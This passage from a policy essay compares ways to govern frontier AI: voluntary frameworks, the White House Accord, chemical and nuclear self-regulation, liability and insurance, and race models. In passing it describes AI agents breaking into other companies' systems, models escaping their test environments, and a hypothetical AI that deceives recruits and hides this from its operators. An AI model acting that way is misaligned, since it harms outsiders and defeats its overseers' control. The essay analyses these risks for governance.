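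The companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, but several missed the deadline. xAI published a draft in time, but TechCrunch reported in May that the draft applied only to unspecified future models and that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final version.

Two developers have since made some of their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

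Critics objected to the clause when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025), but it makes some sense for misuse. If a rival's model will help anyone make a biological weapon, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm, because a terrorist can use the rival's model instead. The reasoning doesn't work for a model that might break out of its test environment. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any less likely to get into a stranger's network, and a second poorly contained model adds to the danger.

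The clause could also lower standards if every developer adopted it. Each could reduce its safeguards to just above the least careful company's, much as the two teams in the earlier model undercut each other. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, when it has a commercial reason to decide that it is.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the framework's highest level of cybersecurity risk, it still referred readers to the April 2025 update.

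Anthropic's 2023 policy went further, committing the company to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company's new policy argues that if careful developers stop and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

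The two-team model supports part of this argument, because disaster became more likely when the leader alone returned to total safety. But Anthropic has kept its promise only for when it has a long lead and would give up little by pausing. The policy no longer commits it to stop in a close race, when competition is most likely to make a developer careless.

To its credit, Anthropic later decided to delay a training run by at least six weeks, which shows that a company may do more than it has promised. But nobody outside the company could have counted on the delay, including rivals deciding whether they could slow down without falling behind.

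OpenAI has also said that it wants common rules. In late November 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies aren't put at a commercial disadvantage. It added that it had paused in September despite losses to its competitors. A company may exaggerate the losses caused by its own caution, but the racing models predict this disadvantage.

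### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments.

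Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the document at length. Each company agrees to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
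3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

These arrangements are sensible and more specific than much of what companies promised in 2023. Their weakness is the phrase "as intended", because the company decides what it intends. Suppose Northgate installs a filter designed to catch 60 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon. The auditor tests it, finds that it catches 60 percent, and correctly reports that it works as intended, even though four in ten dangerous requests still get through.

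A common standard would fix this, but the Accord does not set one. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to meet regularly and set standards themselves. Its four layers also do not limit how fast a company may develop its models, although some signatories had called for a slower pace that month. In one formal model, the Accord would not slow the race.

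The companies may have had a legal reason to avoid the subject of speed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that even their meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Plaintiffs have already filed suit alleging that the companies coordinated to "pace" AI development. A law that slowed every developer would not require them to agree on a pace among themselves.

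The Accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and several bills in Congress would make independent audits compulsory. Crowell & Moring point out that the Accord does not support legislating immediately. Voluntary commitments can therefore lead to a law, but they can also delay one if legislators decide that the companies already have the problem under control.

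Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations had argued against that conclusion in a letter to the Senate. They welcomed the developers' recent promises of transparency but said the promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

### The December deadline

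Members of the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the Accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

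No law or penalty enforces these dates. The companies voluntarily agreed to the commitments in September and to the dates in December. The Super Intelligence Force has no evident power to punish a company that is late. Trump gave it the job of coordinating the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He also gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Because its stated purpose is to help America win, it may be reluctant to slow down an American company that misses a safety deadline.

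The companies still have reasons to comply. Missing such a public deadline would embarrass them, and the administration got OpenAI and Anthropic to limit access to models earlier in the year. One of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. A developer that falsely claimed to have an auditor might face a similar case, but it could avoid one by admitting that it was still looking.

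Meeting the deadline is also much easier than making a model safe. Northgate could hire an auditor on 30 December, give it two weeks with N4, and still meet the deadline. How much access and time auditors get will be a better test of the Accord than whether all six companies have hired one by January.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

The chemical industry, like AI developers, wrote its own safety rules after frightening the public. In December 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required members to commit to codes of practice on pollution, emergency planning and other matters. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspections or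 set explicit penalties for breaking the codes.

In "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government to estimate how much a factory of a given size and type would pollute, then tracked how factories performed against that estimate from 1987 to 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

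That doesn't prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. Companies with a bad record have more reason to join a programme that might improve their reputation, and they may find it harder to change. But if companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it requires, some will. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later tried to account for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable non-member plants.

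In another study that year, the same two researchers reached the opposite conclusion about accidents, estimating that Responsible Care reduced them by about 69 percent, or three a year for every 100 plants. The difference may arise because an explosion damages the company's own plant and brings it bad publicity, while a little extra pollution affects neighbours who may never find out where it came from.

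If that explanation is right, voluntary commitments should work better against some AI risks than others. OpenAI has strong reasons to stop its agents from breaking into other companies, now that the public knows the agents were OpenAI's. When a model gives a stranger slightly too much help with making or using a weapon, the harm is more like the pollution, because investigators may never trace the help back to the developer.

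The nuclear industry's record is more encouraging. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in March 1979, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes engineers from other nuclear companies. It grades the plants and discusses the results with the heads of the companies, so executives whose plants do poorly have to face their peers. The industry's insurer also charges more for plants with poor grades.

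Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. The decline wasn't all due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience.

The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because nuclear power companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. The companies also had little reason to hide good ideas from each other, because most sold electricity in their own regions without competition. A company in Pennsylvania could help one in Georgia run a safer reactor without losing customers.

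INPO also had the regulator's backing. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Senior executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO pressed the owner's board to change the leadership.

### When self-regulation holds

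The Accord has more in common with Responsible Care than with INPO, although its outside auditors are an improvement on the early chemical programme.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the members | Inspectors from a shared institute | No compulsory outside check | An auditor that each company hires |
| What a careless member risks | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, a shutdown by the regulator | Little under the programme itself | Mainly embarrassment |
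| Whether members compete for customers | Hardly at the time | Yes | Yes |
| Who can force a member to stop | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Environmental regulators, for breaches of the law | Nobody under the Accord |

AI developers could copy some of INPO's methods without a new law. They could pay for a single institute, lend it engineers, agree on what counts as a good result and let it grade all of them. They also share some of the nuclear companies' motives, because a disaster caused by one developer could turn the public against all of them.

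But an AI developer can also gain from a rival's smaller accidents. When OpenAI shelves a model, some of the customers waiting for it may go to Anthropic. A developer that lends its best security engineers to a competitor for a month helps that competitor release sooner. Promises don't remove this conflict of interest, which the nuclear companies mostly didn't have.

Voluntary commitments should therefore work for precautions that take little time or money, or that protect the developer as well as outsiders. Companies can share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, warn each other about new attacks, and pay people who report flaws. Promises are much less reliable for a precaution that takes six weeks in a close race and mainly protects outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved the right to take less care when their rivals do, so outsiders can't count on a promise in that situation.

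Two industries are too few to show what makes self-regulation succeed. The absence of competition may have mattered more to INPO's success than the regulator did, in which case AI developers would struggle to imitate it even with a regulator's backing. But INPO never had to replace the law, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the minimum that every plant had to meet, and INPO pushed its members to do better.

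## Why not rely on liability or disclosure?

A government can push developers to take more care while leaving the choice of precautions to them. It can make them pay for harm after it happens, or make them publish what they know about their models and let other people react. Courts can enforce both approaches, unlike most voluntary commitments.

### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that help decide whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

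1. whether the people who run the activity know more about its risks than the authorities do;
2. whether they could pay for all the harm they might cause;
3. whether they might escape a lawsuit;
4. how much each system costs to run.

Liability works well when a dead tree leans over a neighbour's greenhouse. The owner knows the tree better than any inspector and can afford to replace a greenhouse, the neighbour will know whose tree fell, and settling the occasional dispute costs much less than inspecting every garden. Liability works badly for a factory that leaks a slow poison, because the damage may exceed what the factory is worth, and people who fall ill 20 years later may be unable to prove why. Shavell thought that the law broadly follows this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

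### Who knows more

The strongest reason to prefer liability is that it lets frontier developers, who know their models better than any regulator does, choose their own safety tests. If the law requires a particular test and somebody invents a better one, developers must keep running the old test until the regulator changes the rule. A developer that only has to pay for the harm it causes can switch at once.

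It is stronger still if liability is strict, meaning that a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays only if it did not. American law already applies strict liability to blasting with dynamite, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would apply it to frontier developers. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence law requires only well-established precautions, while strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new ones.

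But judges and juries know less than developers too. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan points out that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many outside experts once worked for the developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the models.

Liability can also discourage developers from learning about a danger. Suppose Northgate suspects that N4 could help someone make a biological weapon. If it runs the tests, gets a bad result and releases the model anyway, the result becomes evidence against it. A court may then add punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond compensating the victim. If Northgate never runs the tests, a victim has less evidence to show a jury. Ramakrishnan grants that careful testing can also help a developer's defence, but he still expects liability to deter some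 testing. He finds this disturbing because developers have to supply so much of the knowledge about AI's dangers.

A regulator can require Northgate to run the tests without knowing more than Northgate does. It also knows enough to require basic precautions, such as encrypting model weights. Its lack of knowledge matters more when it has to choose between new safeguards that only the developers understand.

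### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk. The precaution saves society $10 billion on average, so it is worth buying. But if the developer can pay at most $500 billion in damages, the precaution saves the developer only $500 million on average, and a developer that counts only its own losses won't buy it.

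The developer would need at least $2 trillion before the threat of liability made this precaution worth buying. Replacing strict liability with negligence would not help, because the precaution would save the developer only $500 million even if it guaranteed that a court would clear the developer.

Negligence can do better than strict liability when a precaution makes a disaster smaller without making it less likely. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has the same chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. If the developer has $500 billion,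 being sure of persuading the jury would be worth $5 billion, because it would remove a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

A developer that already expects to go bankrupt may become more reckless. Suppose Northgate has $50 billion and expects to owe $80 billion when a lawsuit ends in two years. If it does nothing, its shareholders will lose everything. If it rushes out a new model that has a one in four chance of earning $60 billion, they will keep $30 billion if the model succeeds and be no worse off if it fails. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and notes that for an AI developer it could mean racing faster.

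### Who escapes a lawsuit

A victim can't sue without knowing whose model did the damage. If Northgate runs N4 on its own computers, the company can keep records of what people use it for. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, a hacker's victims may never find out whether the hacker used N4 or another model. Publishing the weights makes misuse easier, but it also makes a lawsuit less likely to succeed. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

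Under negligence law, the victim must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. This means showing that the four weeks of testing Northgate skipped would probably have revealed the fault and led Northgate to fix it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes that such problems of proof systematically disadvantage people harmed by AI.

Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, because American courts have often relaxed the rules when victims faced an unfair burden. When a company fails to warn people about a danger, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have followed a warning. Courts also made it much easier for workers who developed cancer from asbestos to sue the manufacturers, even though few could prove whose asbestos was responsible. Courts could do something similar for AI.

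A developer can expect to pay no damages for a catastrophe that leaves no courts or no survivors, however obvious its fault. Changing the rules of evidence would not fix this.

Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts deal only with the cases where something went wrong, while regulators have to check everyone. But there are few frontier developers to check. Spending $50 million a year on each of ten developers would cost $500 million, a twentieth of the expected loss from the $10 trillion risk. Liability also has substantial costs, including lawyers, courts and duplicated insurance. Geistfeld notes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' health insurance already covers, and that the public pays for both through higher prices.

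### Charging for near misses

Weil makes the best case for relying on liability anyway. He accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a harm too large for anyone to pay for. He proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

He imagines an AI system that recruits people for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its operators. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages.

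American courts would currently resist such an award. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to set those damages at many times the compensation (here, 200 times). Weil says state courts or legislatures could change both rules.

How well the proposal works depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose the developer with $500 billion could prevent near misses as well as the $10 trillion disaster by taking its $2 billion precaution. If a near miss has a one in ten chance of happening, a court has to award $100 billion for the developer's expected payment to equal the full $10 billion. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award must be, until the developer can't pay it.

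| Chance of a near miss | Award needed to charge for the full risk | What the precaution saves the developer on average | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 billion | $10.5 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | $5.5 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion | No |
| None | No case to bring | $0.5 billion | No |

In this example, near misses only need to be more than three times as likely as the disaster, so they can still be uncommon. That makes Weil's idea much more promising than ordinary damages, though he acknowledges that it works poorly if developers expect near misses to be rare.

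A developer might also find a cheap way to prevent near misses without preventing the disaster. Suppose near misses have a 1 in 100 chance, and a $100 million fix that stops them would save the developer $5 billion. After that, the $2 billion precaution would save only another $500 million, so the developer wouldn't take it and the risk of disaster would stay the same. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen. He wants punitive damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

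Juries would have to estimate that large risk, and their estimates could differ widely. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. If a jury thought the same failure had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, his method would add $10 million in damages, but a jury that put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would add $1 billion.

Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, and must do so before any accident has provided evidence. This is a good argument against a performance floor, but a less convincing one against a simple effort floor. If isolating a test properly costs $5 million, a regulator can require that isolation without knowing which of the two juries is right.

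### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. Developers would pay for the risk before any harm occurred, and insurers, with their own money at stake, would have a reason to check developers' precautions. A developer that couldn't afford insurance, or raise enough money to cover the risk itself, could not deploy the model. Weil calls this a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation. It is close to a minimum safety requirement, except that insurers would decide what is safe enough.

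Insurers can't currently cover risks this large. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks (CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026). A $10 trillion harm would be more than 33,000 times as large. A law requiring cover for the whole harm would amount to a ban, because nobody could buy that much. If the law required $300 million of cover, the insurer's expected loss from a 1 in 1,000 risk would be $300,000, and no discount on that premium would persuade a developer to spend $2 billion.

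Insurers have good reasons to be reluctant to cover AI-related damage. They can pay for house fires because most houses don't burn down on the same day, but one fault in a widely used AI model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. Insurers also can't easily see which models a business runs or how it controls them. CSIS reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies.

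The market may improve, but insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature and is not an encouraging precedent. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making their customers more secure. Insurers routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

A government could pay for losses beyond what insurers can cover, as the United States does for nuclear power under a 1957 law. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies on the nuclear model. Weil objects to that law's limit on what the operator must pay. The law helps compensate victims, but the limit relieves the operator of responsibility for the worst accidents, the kind he most wants AI developers to worry about.

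### Full liability in a race

Developers that could pay for all the harm they cause might still race. In the earlier example based on Choi and colleagues' model, two firms rush out untested systems when the first to release keeps 65 percent of the market, even though a firm whose system is unsafe owes $10 billion. If $10 billion is the entire harm, the firms rush despite expecting to pay for all of it.

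If the liability were $12 billion instead, each firm would earn more by testing, whatever its rival did. Damages somewhat higher than the harm can therefore stop a race between firms that can pay them. But a court would have to base the extra amount on how much a firm could gain by beating its rivals, which courts do not normally consider when they compensate victims.

Liability also doesn't make a developer pay for the pressure it puts on other developers. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model's weights, and Chinese developers learn from the model and catch up. OpenAI hurries in response, and its next system harms someone. A court would not plausibly hold Meta responsible. Weil says that slowing a race may require other policies, such as international agreements and exemptions from competition law.

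### How disclosure could make developers safer

Economists have known since the early 1980s that companies may publish bad news about their products even if no law requires it. Suppose three developers have models with one, three and five dangerous faults. Buyers know these numbers but not which developer has which, so they assume that a developer that says nothing has three, the average. The safest developer publishes its result to stand out. Buyers then assume that the other two have four faults on average, so the developer with three publishes as well, which reveals that the last developer has five.

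Disclosure works only if buyers care about the faults, can understand and trust the results, and know that every developer has run the tests. Otherwise, a developer that reports no faults may simply not have tested for them. A disclosure duty can help by making developers publish results in a form that buyers can compare. But a law that requires developers to publish results but not to run tests gives them another reason to avoid tests that might embarrass them. Penalties must also be large enough to deter developers from hiding results. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts SB 53 with an earlier bill that focused on liability for harm.

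Customers will use safety disclosures mainly to protect themselves. Suppose a bank is choosing between two models. One would save it $50,000 more a year but is more likely to go wrong, which would cost the bank an extra $10,000 a year on average and cost strangers an extra $200,000. Even after reading every safety report, the bank would come out $40,000 a year ahead by choosing the riskier model. Disclosure would change its decision only if it cared enough about the strangers or expected to pay for the harm to them.

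Investors have a similar limitation. They can't lose more than they invested, so a developer's harm to strangers affects them mostly through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has more at stake, because a catastrophe would damage most of what it owns. But the fund would bear the full cost of investigating a developer and pressing it to change, while other funds would share the benefit.

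The pollution reports used to study Responsible Care show that disclosure can protect third parties. When the American government first published them in 1989, the companies named in them lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day, according to James Hamilton's "Pollution as News" (1995). Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later reduced their emissions more than their competitors did. Investors may have cared about people living near the plants, but they also had reason to fear clean-up costs, lawsuits and new rules. Publishing an AI developer's test results would probably affect its share price much less if nobody could make the developer pay for harm.

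Employees may do more to protect outsiders than customers or investors do. They understand the tests, many care about the consequences, and a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. However, they often know about problems before the public does, so they may learn little from a published report. They may also own shares that will be worth more if the launch goes ahead on time.

Lawsuits can reveal information that a company would prefer not to publish. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. They allege that the company moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google's Gemini by one day and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan cites a review of several studies that found that the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more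 than the money they have to pay.

### Where a safety floor is still needed

Whether liability and disclosure could replace minimum safety requirements depends on the harm. A customer who wants N4 to do their accounts can compare models before buying and ask for compensation if it makes mistakes. Developers' standard contracts often limit that compensation to a year's fees, but contract law would be a better way to address this than requiring a minimum level of safety from every frontier model.

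Liability could also be mostly sufficient for an ordinary break-in, since the developer can afford to pay. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that gave it a say in the tests. After the break-in, it asked OpenAI for a complete record of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the case. Clear liability would put a company like Hugging Face in a stronger position. A duty to report break-ins would help victims that can't detect them as quickly as Hugging Face did, or can't find out whose agents were responsible.

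Minimum safety requirements are hardest to replace with liability or disclosure when the risk is a biological weapon or an AI system that nobody can control. The harm might be more than any developer could pay for, and there might be no court to sue in afterwards. There might also be no near misses to learn from, and customers would learn little about these dangers from using the product.

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. As models have become more dangerous, he has come to think the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks, and let independent bodies check that they do. Weil still wants to rely mainly on liability, with regulation filling the gaps.

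They agree that the law should use both liability and safety regulation, and economic theory supports this. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better for society, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape paying. A required test produces evidence that liability alone would discourage a developer from gathering. If Northgate skips the test, a victim can also prove the omission much more easily than a general lack of care.

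Liability gives developers a reason to do more than the minimum. Suppose the law requires eight weeks of tests, and in the seventh week Northgate discovers a danger that the required tests don't cover. Northgate has a reason to delay the release if it can still be held liable. If completing the tests protected it from every lawsuit, it could release the model on schedule without addressing the danger.

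## Would a binding floor make the race safer?

If the law required every developer to keep its safety at or above a certain level, no developer could win by going below it. In the earlier two-team race, where the leader has an advantage of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the law forbade any safety level below 0.8, the winning team would have a safety level of at least 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to at most 20 percent.

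In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a legal minimum safety level of 0.8 would reduce the chance of disaster to below 20 percent when one team leads. The follower can overtake only by setting its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the follower can't go below 0.8, the leader can raise its own safety almost to 1 and still win. The chance of disaster would stay at 20 percent only if the teams were level, because each would then cut its safety to the legal minimum.

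This law raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to nearly 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to nearly 0.5. Developers that compete hard can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a floor.

A floor can help even if the leader already exceeds it, provided it is above the level to which the least careful developer would drop to win. For example, if the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 because the follower could drop to 0.2, a floor of 0.3 limits how far the follower can drop, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.5. A floor of 0.1 would change nothing, because neither team would go that low.

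### Cheating and measurement

This result assumes that a regulator can measure safety and that nobody cheats. But when the leader is close to total safety, a follower could win by secretly dropping its safety just below 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from about 0.5 to about 0.8. Even if followers caught cheating got nothing, the regulator would have to catch more than three in eight to make cheating unprofitable.

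One developer's cheating can also lead others to cheat. People in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. The researchers conclude that effective rules may need to make safe development a workable strategy under competition. A floor can do that only if developers believe their rivals are obeying it.

Poor measurement could do as much damage as cheating. Suppose the regulator treats eight weeks of testing as proof of a safety level of 0.8. Northgate spends the eight weeks on tests it expects N4 to pass, and N4's real safety level is 0.5. Northgate has obeyed the law, but the chance of disaster if it wins is 50 percent instead of 20.

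The two-team model also treats each team's capability as fixed, so a team that a floor forces to be safer can't compensate by working faster, as a real developer can.

### Why developers might race faster

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper from November 2026, Texas A&M economist Li Gan studies the speed of the race. The paper considers three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make its models more capable, and safety research.

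At full speed, each developer puts 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, by which Gan means AI escaping its developers' control and pursuing goals they did not intend. More capable models are more dangerous, and so are sudden jumps in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5 percent rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent.

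Developers who go more slowly know more about safety at each stage, but they also spend longer at each dangerous stage. If they learned nothing in the extra time, a delay would only add to the danger. With Gan's figures, they learn quickly enough for a delay to help.

Whether a developer accepts a delay depends on what it would lose. The winner gets a prize worth half the industry's total value at the end. A developer that arrives a year before two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three arrive together. In a level race, waiting another month reduces a developer's expected payoff by 2.5 percent through worse odds, and by another 0.25 percent because the payoff comes later.

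The developer's own delay also removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. The developer therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the total danger by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, which Gan calls the developer's "hurdle". If a common rule slows everyone equally, nobody's odds of winning change and the developers count all of the danger, so the hurdle is only 0.25 percent.

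Suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 50 percent. Racing developers would accept another month's delay only if a delay by everyone raised that chance to about 54 percent. Under a common rule, the same developers would accept the delay if it raised the chance to about 50.1 percent.

Gan then works out what happens under different rules.

| Rule | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
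|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 75% |
| Every developer spends 10% on safety | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| Every developer spends 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One developer limits its research to 0.06% | 35% for each rival | 57% |
| Every developer limits its research to 10% | 10% | 52% |
| Every developer limits its research to 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Every developer limits its research to 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

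An effort floor that raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, but still leaves it at more than one in two. The risk stays this high partly because five times as much computing power makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast, and partly because the developers race faster. Once models are safer, a month's delay removes less danger, so developers see less reason to wait.

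Gan measures this offsetting more directly by supposing that safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If developers didn't change speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. In the cases he tries with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels only 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

The model may also exaggerate how much developers could speed up under a floor. Its developers can spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety and 75 percent on capability research, with none left for customers, because Gan omits customers' payments from what developers try to maximise. A real developer that stopped serving its customers would soon have trouble paying for its computers.

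### Limits on pace

A common limit on capability research has a much larger effect in this model. The limit that is best for the developers as a group, 0.06 percent, is close to a pause. It lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best limit is 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, still lower than the 53.6 percent under the 25 percent safety share.

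If one developer adopts the 0.06 percent limit alone, it achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that would come from binding all three. Its two rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. By Gan's formulas, the developer's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1 percent. That is a lot to give up voluntarily. A promise by all three to slow down wouldn't hold either, because each could gain by breaking it.

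This is why Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race. The Accord asks developers for controls and audits but leaves them free to choose how much capability research to do, so their hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. It would stay there even if Congress made the audits compulsory. The audits could still reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work. But even a safety share of 25 percent, which the Accord doesn't require, would leave a 53.6 percent chance of catastrophe. The model doesn't include other possible benefits of audits, such as discovering that a company's monitoring has failed.

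Gan finds one way to slow the race without limiting research. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, companies delay publication or keep some findings private. Gan's model also covers only catastrophes from loss of control, so it leaves out the danger that publication would help someone make a weapon.

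The reward for winning causes much of the danger in this model. If developers had the same chance of winning however fast they went, they would spend 0.33 percent on capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If they still raced for the prize but each took into account all the danger its research added to the industry, the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule to the contest for the prize, averaging over the two orders in which the contest and the disregard for added danger can be removed.

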